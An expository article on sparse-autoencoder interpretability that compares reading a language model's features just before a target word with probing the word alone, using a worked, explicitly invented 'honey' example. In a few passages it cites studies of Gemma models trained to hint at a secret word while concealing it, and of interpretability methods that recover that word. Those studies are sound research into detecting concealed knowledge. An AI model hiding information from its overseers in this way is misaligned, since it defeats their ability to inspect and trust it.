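# Finding the features that predict a word: reading a language model just before the word, compared with feeding it the word alone

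## What a language model holds at each word, and how a sparse autoencoder reads it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Interpretability research tries to work out how such a network turns input text into a prediction. Since about 2023, one of the field's standard tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of active "features". Many features match something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a famous bridge.

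People who use a sparse autoencoder often want to find the features that belong to one particular word, the target word. There are two obvious ways to do this. In a pre-target reading, a researcher stops the model inside a sentence just before the target word, passes its internal state through the autoencoder and sees which features predict the word. In an isolated-token probe, the researcher feeds the model the word alone and records which features activate. The probe takes less compute and is easier to control, but it leaves many features inactive. No published study seems to run both methods on the same words with the same autoencoder, so a comparison has to draw on separate experiments. It also has to start with where in a sentence, and how deep in the network, a model keeps information about a word.

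### One vector for every token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed; that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. The model swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

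h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

This running total is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

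Attention in these models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the vector at "is" can hold only what the model has worked out from "The capital of France is". Replacing "Paris" with "lovely" would leave that vector unchanged in every layer, so anything it contains about Paris is a prediction. The vector at "Paris" can draw on the word itself, but the model uses that vector to predict the full stop. A word fed in alone has nothing before it except, usually, a start token, whose vector is unlike those at other positions.

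Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that the residual stream at each position starts out representing the token just read, while training pushes it to end up as a prediction of the next one. Its content therefore has to shift by one token somewhere in the layers between.

### Following one position up the layers

The early tool for watching that shift was the logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the layers in between, which shows how the model would rank the vocabulary if it stopped at each one. These rankings might not make sense, since a model could in principle use different coordinates in each layer. nostalgebraist attributes the method's success to the fact that layers only add to the stream,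 which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. In GPT-2, the top-ranked tokens were often sensible well before the last layer. After the fragment "an aut", earlier layers favoured "oreceptor", and later ones settled on the correct "oregressive".

Lys and colleagues ran the same lens on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as it read a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. One stretch of the text goes "musical chord into the intensities of its". The position of "chord" gives a clean trace:

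| Layers | Token the lens returns at "chord" |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | chord |
| 10 | chords |
| 11–17 | itself |
| 18–26 | into |

The stream initially matches the word just read, then matches neither that word nor the next, and reaches the correct next token several layers before the last. The results at neighbouring words are less clear. At "musical", the lens returns "musical" through layer 20 and then switches to "instrument", a reasonable but wrong guess. At "the", the top layers give "various" and "frequency", while the next word in the article is "intensities". Several middle layers decode to fragments of programming code.

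To test more than one passage, Lys and colleagues took 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia text and counted how often the current token, or the next one, appeared among the lens's top five. In Gemma-2-2B, they place the switch from the current token to the next at around layer 17. They found a similar switch at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and note that tokens in the same sequence can switch at different depths. So through most of the layers, the lens's top five at a typical position are still more likely to include the current token than the next one.

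GPT-2 had looked different. In that model, nostalgebraist expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, but reported that the early layers almost never looked like the input. An addendum to the post qualifies this by tracking the input token's rank through the layers. The rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, and one rare word, "plasma", survived strikingly well. The current token was still there, but ranked too low to appear in a display of top guesses. The lens picks out whatever lines up with the unembedding, so a word's absence from its list is weak evidence that the stream lacks the word.

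Better evidence for the first half of the shift comes from a method that doesn't use the unembedding. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated how much the cluster reveals about the token at that position, and how much about the token the model has to predict. In a left-to-right language model, information about the current token fell with depth, while information about the token to be predicted rose. A model with the same architecture and data, but trained to fill in masked words, first lost information about the current token and then recovered it in its top layers. So the shift results from the training goal, which is to predict the next word.

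The two processes overlap more than the trace at "chord" suggests. Lombardo and colleagues trained a separate correction for each layer, applied before the unembedding, in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In their 32-billion-parameter examples, the corrected lens ranked the model's final top prediction first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The plain logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final layers. Some of that 20% may reflect only common word pairs, since a trained correction can learn which token usually follows which. Still, early layers do hold a weak forecast, in a form that the unembedding cannot read.

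Between the first and last layers, a position also holds much that is neither its current token nor the next. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium a prompt with one solved example, that the capital of France is Paris, followed by the same question about Poland. They decoded the stream at the last position, whose own token only introduces the answer. For the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moved in the ranking of decoded tokens. At layer 18 the top token was "Poland", which is neither the current token nor the answer. The feed-forward part of layer 19 then added its output, and the top token became "Warsaw". When they inserted that kind of output into unrelated text where the stream decoded to "China", it pushed the stream towards "Beijing", although across the whole set of countries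 the right capital reached first place only 21.3% of the time.

Larger models seem to do more of this. The Anthropic researchers use the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates the average effect of a vector on the model's later output. In one test they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens returned "orange" across a range of layers and switched to "edly", the next fragment, only in the final layers. Over many texts, the lens's match with the model's actual next token was near zero in most early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few. A researcher who reads the stream just before a target word should therefore expect the middle layers to hold topics, instructions and half-finished inferences as well as the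 coming word, and the last few layers to hold less of this other material.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes a vector apart

A lens can only translate a residual stream into tokens, and much of what the stream holds is not a token. The individual numbers in a model's vectors don't help much either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has numbers to store them in by giving each thing its own direction in the space of vectors. On this hypothesis, the scheme works because only a few things are present at once, so each vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, which the autoencoder has to learn.

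It does so in two steps, which Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position and one layer. Each feature has a column in the encoder matrix W_enc. Multiplying x by that column measures how far x points in the feature's direction, and adding the bias b_enc makes the feature easier or harder to activate. The function σ sets most of the results to zero; in the simplest version, it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, z, is the list of feature activations. In the second step, each active feature contributes its row of the decoder matrix W_dec, scaled by its activation. The sum of these rows, plus a bias, is x̂, the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction of x.

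Training rewards a good copy made from few parts. The classic loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second charges for every bit of activation, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the second term by the length of the feature's decoder vector, because otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the charge with tiny activations and very long vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the charge altogether. Their version, called TopK, keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the rest.

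The number of features active on a token is called L0. With TopK, L0 equals k, and Gao and colleagues report results for k = 32 and k = 128, among other values. Templeton and colleagues found an average L0 below 300 in each of three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Even in the smallest, fewer than 3 features in 10,000 are active on a token on average. A feature is normally inactive, so its inactivity on any one input means very little.

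A case small enough to work by hand shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers and the autoencoder three features, which is already one more than the space has dimensions. Let every feature read and write along the same direction, and let all the biases be zero:

- Feature A, "the last token was *is*", has direction (1, 0).
- Feature B, "*Paris* comes next", has direction (0, 1).
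- Feature C, "the last token was *Paris*", has direction (−0.6, −0.8).

In "The capital of France is Paris", suppose the vector at "is" is (1, 3). Feature A gets 1 and feature B gets 3. Feature C gets 1 × (−0.6) + 3 × (−0.8) = −3, which σ sets to zero. The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 3 × (0, 1) and recovers (1, 3) exactly. At the next token, suppose the vector is (−3, −4). A and B are negative, so σ sets them to zero. C gets 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the decoder multiplies 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) to recover (−3, −4).

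| Token just read | x | Activations of A, B, C | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 0 | 2 |
| Paris | (−3, −4) | 0, 0, 5 | 1 |

Because of the bias, a feature with a value of zero may be absent from the vector or present too weakly to register. Suppose feature A has a bias of −0.5 and the vector at "is" equals (0.4, 3). Feature A's value is then set to zero, because 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 is negative. The vector still points slightly in A's direction, but the autoencoder leaves A out of its list and rebuilds the vector as (0, 3).

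Real autoencoders lose more than this. The ones Templeton and colleagues trained account for at least 65% of the variance in the vectors they rebuild, and about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active across a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of these dead features to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. But when they replaced GPT-4's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. If a search through the features finds nothing for a word, the model may still represent that word in the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to learn.

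An autoencoder of this kind also works only on the layer it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that it was late enough to contain many features but came before the vectors become specialised for predicting the next token. That layer is a sensible choice for a general catalogue of features, but it may be slightly too early for finding the ones that favour a particular next word.

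### Input features, output features and the position of a word

Liu and Deng argue that a feature is a pair of an encoder column, which determines when the feature switches on, and a decoder row, which determines what it adds to the stream. Either half can have a clear meaning even when the other does not. An input feature, such as A or C in the toy case, mainly responds to text the model has already read. An output feature, such as B, mainly raises the probability of particular next tokens.

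Anthropic researchers often label the second kind with the word "say". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for "Dallas", which is in the prompt, and others they call "say a capital" and "say Austin", which push towards the answer. Between them sit features for "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. (These come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding its residual stream, but the distinction carries over.)

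As "Texas" shows, input features and output features are the ends of a range. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the logit lens assigns to it. The input score measures how well those tokens match the feature's activations, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on the model's generated text. A feature can score high on one, both or neither. Lindsey and colleagues found a "green" feature that plays both roles. It is active on the word "green" in all sorts of contexts, including misspellings, and the model also uses it in a poem to plan "green" as a coming rhyme. Where features fall on the range depends partly on depth, with output features generally more common towards the top of the network.

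Features that predict a word act at the token before it. In the prompt that Merullo and colleagues used, "Paris" is the answer to the solved example. At the token "Paris", input features for Paris, France or capital cities may well respond, but any active output features predict what follows the answer, which is the start of the next question. A "say Paris" feature would act one position earlier, at the colon that introduces the answer.

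Preparation for a word can begin even earlier. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate rhyme, "habit", were active on the line break between the two lines. Steering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at that line break. The "say rabbit" features, by contrast, appeared on the last token before "rabbit".

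## The two procedures, step by step

Both procedures produce a list of active features, but reading the model just before the word takes more steps because it averages over many sentences and compares them with controls.

### The pre-target reading

1. Collect sentences that contain the target word.
2. Keep those in which the model gives the word a reasonable probability.
3. Run the model on each sentence.
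4. At the chosen layer, take the vector one position before the target's first token.
5. Pass the vector through the encoder to get the feature activations.
6. Average each feature's activation over the sentences.
7. Do the same for matched control sentences that continue with other words, and subtract that average.
8. Rank the features by the difference.

None of these steps requires the model to generate text. Its prediction for the next token is complete once the last layer has run at the position before that token. Generation would only pick a token from the resulting probabilities and run the model again with that token added. The researcher already knows the next word because it is in the sentence, and the same run produces both the vector and the probability for step 2.

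It also makes no difference whether the sentence stops before the target. For "Bees turn nectar into honey", a researcher can feed in "Bees turn nectar into" and read the last position, or feed in the whole sentence and go back one position from "honey". Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, write the rule as

A(x)_i = A(x_≤i)_i

where A(x)_i is the vector at position i when the model reads the text x, and x_≤i is the same text cut off after position i. The rule follows from causal attention. Running the whole text is usually more convenient, because one pass gives the vector before every word in it. A cut does have to fall between tokens. Many vocabularies store a space as part of the word after it, so that " honey" is a single token. If the cut text ends with that space, its last token is one that the full sentence never contained, and the vector changes.

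Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, describes a "say capital" transcoder feature in Gemma-2-2B, which is the kind of feature a pre-target reading should find. It responds mostly to function words such as "is" and "the". Across a set of varied prompts, its highest activation, 63.31, came immediately before the word "capital".

### Control sentences and the contrast score

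Steps 6 to 8 amount to one formula. For feature j,

contrast_j = (mean activation before the target) − (mean activation before the control words)

Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, use a score of this form to find features for grammatical constructions such as the passive voice. They use pairs of sentences that differ only in construction, not in meaning, and average over every token in a sentence, whereas a pre-target reading uses one position per sentence. Some evidence favours a single position. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that ask for a direct answer. In that study, features taken at the first step of generation worked consistently better than features pooled over the whole sequence.

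Each vector has to be encoded before averaging. Suppose a feature's encoder gives +4 in one sentence and −4 in another. Encoding first turns the −4 into zero, so the average is 2. If the two vectors are averaged first, the result is zero and the feature disappears. Harel-Canada and Sahai add that an autoencoder trains on the vectors of single tokens, so an averaged vector is unlike anything in its training data.

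A useful control sentence changes the earlier text enough that the model predicts a different word, but keeps the rest the same, especially the last token and the grammar. For "Bees turn nectar into", the control could be "Mills turn wheat into". Changing only the target word doesn't work, because the vector before it stays the same and every feature gets a contrast of zero.

Subtraction is mainly meant to remove dense features, which are active on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts them into types, including features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph and features that make tokens with a particular first letter more or less likely. A position feature should cancel if the controls have the same layout, but a first-letter feature might not unless some control words begin with the same letter as the target.

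Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, saw this cancellation in GPT-2 XL. They subtracted the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The dense features nearly vanished, and almost all of the strongest remaining features were interpretable.

Ranking on raw activation gives weaker results. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each hint at a secret word without saying it. They ranked features by their plain average activation over the model's reply. For 35% of the models, the top feature pointed to the secret word in at least one of ten replies. Allowing the top five features raised this to 55%. They suggest using how often each feature activates to filter out overly general ones.

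### The isolated-token probe

1. Choose the form of the word, with or without a leading space.
2. Put a start token in front of it, or leave it out.
3. Run the model on this very short text.
4. At the chosen layer, take the vector at the word's last token.
5. Pass the vector through the encoder.
6. Record the features whose activation is above a threshold.

The leading space matters because " honey" and "honey" are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, with separate vectors. In running English text, the word nearly always has a space before it, so the spaced form better matches a pre-target reading. The unspaced form appears mostly when the word opens a text or follows a bracket or quotation mark.

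Dooms and Wilhelm put a start token before the word, as do Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Input to Output*. Without it, the word would take the first position in the text, where the model's vectors are unusual. Each text is only two tokens long, so the probe takes little enough compute to run on an entire vocabulary. Liu and colleagues scan 255,994 tokens of Gemma-2-2B in 511,988 positions. Their tool also accepts templates that put an ordinary word such as "The" before the token, and the choice of template can determine whether a feature activates. One feature in layer 18 did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens after a bare start token, but when "Despite" was added in between, it activated on 39 of them, including "soundness" and "flawless".

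Researchers use different thresholds for calling a feature active. The lowest possible threshold is zero, with any activation above it counting as active. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), which measures features at the last token of 2,048 Wikipedia passages, uses a threshold of 0.000001 and leaves out features that are almost never or almost always active. Dooms and Wilhelm call a feature strongly active on a single token only if its activation exceeds 5. A feature at 0.3 passes the first paper's threshold but not theirs, so any count of silent features depends on the threshold used. Thresholds also don't carry over from one autoencoder to another, because their activations can have different scales.

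### One word, both ways

The following example runs both procedures on "honey". All of its numbers are invented.

| Text before "honey" | Probability of "honey" | Matched control | Control word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees turn nectar into | 0.81 | Mills turn wheat into | flour |
| The beekeeper sold me a jar of | 0.62 | The dairyman sold me a jar of | cream |
| Winnie-the-Pooh loves to eat | 0.44 | Bugs Bunny loves to eat | carrots |

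A fourth sentence, "On Tuesday she bought some honey", gives the word a probability of 0.004. With a cut-off of 0.1, it drops out.

Suppose a feature for "a noun comes next" has activations of 9, 8 and 10 at the last token before "honey", and 10, 8 and 9 at the last token of the controls. Both means are 9, so its contrast is zero. A "say honey" feature has activations of 6, 4 and 5 before "honey" and zero in all the controls, so its contrast is 5. The table adds four more features, and its last column gives the result of the isolated-token probe.

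| Feature | Mean before "honey" | Mean in controls | Contrast | "honey" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a noun comes next | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| say honey | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| bees and beekeeping | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| sweet foods | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| the last token was "honey" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| second token of a text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

When features are ranked by raw activation, "a noun comes next" is first, well ahead of "say honey". It helps to predict "honey", but it helps just as much with "flour", "cream" and "carrots". After the subtraction, it drops out of the ranking and "say honey" moves to the top. A quick way to check a candidate like "say honey" is to multiply its decoder row by the unembedding, as Liu and Deng do. A true "say honey" feature should give " honey" one of the highest logits.

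The probe gives a different list. Its strongest feature recognises "honey" as the token just read. The "say honey" feature is inactive, because a text containing only "honey" gives the model no reason to expect the same word again. Only the features for bees and sweet foods appear on both lists. The probe's list has its own misleading feature, "second token of a text", which would respond to any word in that position. Running the probe on "flour" and "cream" too, and subtracting those results, would remove it.

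The bee feature still ranks second in the pre-target reading, although it may reflect the subject of the sentences more than the coming word. Adding controls that are about bees but lead to other words, such as "Bees live in a" and "The beekeeper was stung by a", can test this. If three such sentences give the bee feature a mean of 5, its mean over all six controls rises from 0 to 2.5 and its contrast falls from 3 to 0.5. The "say honey" feature keeps its contrast of 5 if it stays inactive in the new sentences.

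A score that uses no control sentences would miss this. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses such a score, multiplying a feature's mean activation by log(1/d), where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. If "a noun comes next" is active on 90% of tokens, the bee feature on one in 1,000 and "say honey" on one in 10,000, their scores with natural logarithms are about 0.9, 21 and 46. The noun feature ranks last, but the bee feature still ranks second because topics are rare too.

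The topic and the coming word are hard to separate in real models as well. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses models trained to hint at a secret word, and a method that turns an internal vector into a written explanation. In one model, the explanations named the secret word at 21% of the positions in the user's message, before the model had written any hint, and at 15% of the positions in its reply.

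### Practical traps

If the vocabulary splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", the model predicts only "An" just before the word. Features that favour "An" may also serve many other words, so some of the controls should continue with words that begin with "An". You can then read the model again at "An" to look for features that predict "ger". When a name spans several tokens, Birardi's method also uses the first one, and names such as "New York" need correcting by hand.

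An isolated-token probe should read the word's last piece, the only one at which the model has processed the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) finds that the representation of the whole word emerges there. When Conmy and Nanda read GPT-2 XL at "ger", the last piece of "Anger", the strongest feature was clearly about anger. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses the first piece to represent the word instead. That is a poor choice for finding a word's features, because at "An" the model has not yet processed "ger".

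The vector at a word's last piece does not always represent the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama 2-7B stores as one token, split them artificially, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next tokens as before. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently reading the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Probing a word that fails in this way would probably return features for the letter. The twelve models they tested mostly combined a word's pieces in the first 6–30% of layers, so an autoencoder applied before that point may receive only fragments. Because the comparison needs a single-token version of each word, it cannot measure how often this failure occurs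 in words that are always split.

The probability filter removes contexts where the model gives the target word a low probability. After "On Tuesday she bought some", for example, the active output features probably promote "bread" or "clothes", and including them in the average would dilute the result. But a strict cut-off keeps mainly stock phrases, so the features found may belong to those phrases rather than to the word.

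A word's probability is easy to get wrong. For a word of several tokens, it is usually calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. But if the vocabulary splits "honeymoon" into " honey" and "moon", the probability of the token " honey" also includes the probability of "honeymoon". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1.

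Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give the correction for vocabularies that mark the beginnings of words. They multiply the uncorrected figure by the probability that a new word starts after the target, then divide by the probability that a new word starts where the target does. If these values were, in order, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, the result would be 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.55. The calculation needs the model's prediction after "honey", which is a good reason to run the whole sentence. But for a target of one token, the uncorrected figure may suit the filter better, because the probability the model gives at "into" is for the token " honey", whether that token is the whole word or the start of a longer one.

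Three sentences are too few, because one odd context can dominate the mean. The bee feature in the example averages 3 even though it is inactive before "Winnie-the-Pooh loves to eat honey". Harel-Canada and Sahai guard against this with two further measures. Purity is the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the target side, which would be two thirds for the bee feature and 1 for "say honey". Consistency falls when the contrast varies between the five subject areas they use. They multiply the size of the contrast by both measures, and only about 2–4% of the raw candidates pass. They had 46,579 pairs for 104 constructions, or about 450 each. A rare word may not appear in nearly that many natural sentences that pass the probability filter.

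**Choice of layer.** In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) tracked the probability of each coming word through the layers of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. For the median word, the centre of the change lay at 38–50% of the model's depth, depending on the model. But for 60–89% of words, the change was 90% complete only in the top fifth of the model. An autoencoder at a middle layer will therefore often read a prediction that is still forming, so a pre-target reading should work better with an autoencoder at a later layer.

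The isolated-token probe needs an earlier layer, where the stream still represents the word just read. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reads features at the target word, though inside sentences, in layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The paper drops layer 31 because very few features at the word passed its threshold there, and it suggests that the late layers may mostly represent the next token. A single autoencoder's layer will tend to favour one of the two procedures, so a fair comparison needs at least two layers.

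### What each procedure takes for granted

The pre-target reading rests on these claims:

- Features active just before a word are active because the model is about to produce it. This cannot hold for all of them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) sets features in Gemma 2 to zero at the token where they are strongest, and distinguishes features that mainly affect the next token from those that mainly affect later ones.
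- A feature with a high contrast has a large influence on the word. Birardi found almost no correlation (0.02) between a feature's activation and its influence on the output, and *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also concludes that activation alone is an unreliable guide. Only interventions can settle this for a particular feature.
- The autoencoder has learned a feature for the coming word at the layer in question, and the control sentences differ from the target sentences in little else.

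The isolated-token probe rests on different ones:

- A feature that belongs to the word will respond to it without any context.
- The vector for a word that follows only a start token is similar enough to the autoencoder's training data for its features to mean what they usually mean.
- The features that recognise a word are also the ones that matter when the model predicts it.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer some support for the probe. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of individual attention heads, using only sentences that describe a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Then they fed in the class names alone. For four classes of animal, 15 (mammals) to 25 (reptiles) of the 32 strongest features for the name were also among the 32 most frequent for the descriptions. So a bare word can activate many of the features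 that respond to its meaning in context. But the overlap may include features that respond to almost any prompt, and attention outputs are only one part of what enters the residual stream. A shared feature for "reptile" also may not be one that makes the model say "reptile".

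## What the weights show: which features are built to predict a word

A feature's weights are fixed once the autoencoder's training ends, and they limit what the feature can do. Without running any text, a researcher can compare each feature's encoder column and decoder row with the model's vectors for words to find the features that can favour a target word.

### Matching a feature with words

A model has two vectors for every token. The embedding is the vector that enters the residual stream when the model reads the token. The token's column in the unembedding is the vector that the model multiplies with the final stream to get the token's logit. Liu and Deng compare each half of a feature with one of these:

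recognition scores = w_enc W_Eᵀ

prediction scores = FinalNorm(w_dec) W_U

Here w_enc is the feature's encoder column, w_dec its decoder row, W_E the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding. FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. Each line gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Reading a token with a high recognition score should help activate the feature. When the feature is active, it raises the logits of tokens with high prediction scores. The second line applies the logit lens to one decoder row instead of the whole residual stream.

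The words with the highest prediction scores for one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another feature, they are the word "your" in several languages. A researcher can also start from a target word, such as " honey", and find the features that predict it by multiplying every decoder row by the column for that word and sorting the features by the result.

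An unembedding column represents a spelling, though, and some spellings have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of "bug", where the insect and the software fault share one vector, so a feature for either meaning could score highly. To address this, the paper trains another autoencoder on the unembedding. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", this method attributes the model's preference for "bug" over "insect" mainly to features about software defects.

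### From an activation to a probability

Prediction scores describe what a feature would do at a fixed strength. In a particular sentence, its effect also depends on its activation. Since later layers only add to the stream, the vector that feature i contributes, z_i w_i, is still part of the sum at the top. With h for the final vector and u_t for token t's unembedding column, and ignoring normalisation,

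logit_t = h · u_t = z_i (w_i · u_t) + everything else

so the feature's direct contribution is its activation times the alignment of its decoder row with the target's column.

The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If one logit rises by c and the others stay the same, the odds of that logit's token, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^c.

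In the invented "honey" example, the "say honey" feature had an activation of 6 after "Bees turn nectar into", where the model gave "honey" a probability of 0.81. If the alignment is 0.5, the feature's direct contribution to the logit is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The odds of "honey" are 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, with the feature. Without it, they fall to 4.3/e³, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 0.18. In a sentence where "honey" has a probability of 0.004, adding the same 3 to the logit would raise the probability only to about 0.075.

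A large contribution doesn't have to be specific to the word. The feature for "a noun comes next" had an activation of 9. If its alignment is 0.5 with "honey", "flour" and "cream" alike, it adds 4.5 to all three logits. That is more than "say honey" adds, but it does nothing to make "honey" likelier than "flour". The remedy is again a subtraction:

z_i × w_i · (u_honey − u_flour)

This is zero for the noun feature. For "say honey" it is 3, if that feature's decoder row has no alignment with "flour".

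Gemma and Llama normalise the final vector by dividing it by its overall magnitude, which depends on everything else in the stream, so the weights alone cannot give the size of a feature's contribution in a particular sentence. They can still give the order of the tokens on the feature's list, because the divisor is the same for every token.

### How many features predict a recognisable word

Many features produce lists of unrelated fragments. To count the ones that don't, Liu and Deng started with 23 measures and kept three that overlap only moderately:

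- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens in pairs. "Trust" and "trusts" differ by one edit in six letters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.
- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.
- Entropy measures how evenly the feature's effect is spread over its top 100 tokens. It is low when a few tokens dominate and reaches 4.61 when all 100 are equal.

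A feature has to pass all three tests. With prediction scores, an average of 24.0% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Recognition scores give almost the same U-shaped curve.

In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features pass the test on prediction scores in the early layers, and over 50% pass in the last. The share that passes on recognition scores starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. Around layer 11 of 32, hardly any feature passes either test.

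The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. None of the three measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer and applied the same values to all the others. For prediction scores, that layer is about two thirds of the way up. Half of its features therefore pass each criterion taken singly, whatever the features are like. Moving the thresholds away from the median changes the average share of features that pass on prediction scores a great deal:

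| Threshold percentile | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th (used) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pattern over depth is much more robust. Across this range, the ranking of layers by prediction pass rate correlates at 0.95 or higher with the ranking at the median.

Comparing levels between models is riskier because the entropy thresholds differ. The threshold is 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B, equivalent to an effect concentrated on fewer than two tokens, and 2.91 for Llama, equivalent to about 18 tokens. For recognition scores, the threshold is about 4.60 in all three models, so close to the maximum that a feature can meet it with almost no concentration. The spelling criterion also favors a feature for "trust", "trusts" and "trusted" over one for "big", "large" and "huge".

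As a check, Liu and Deng showed a language model the top five tokens of features that passed all three criteria and of features that failed all three, and asked whether each list had one coherent meaning. Agreement between its answers and the criteria was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out features that passed only one or two criteria made the task easier, so agreement over all features would probably be lower.

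### Why shared embeddings hide the split

Gemma uses one matrix as both its embedding and its unembedding, a design called tied embeddings. Llama 3.1 has two separate matrices. With separate matrices, a word's two vectors can be almost unrelated. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between them in an untied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model. Fitting a linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised the similarity to only 0.574.

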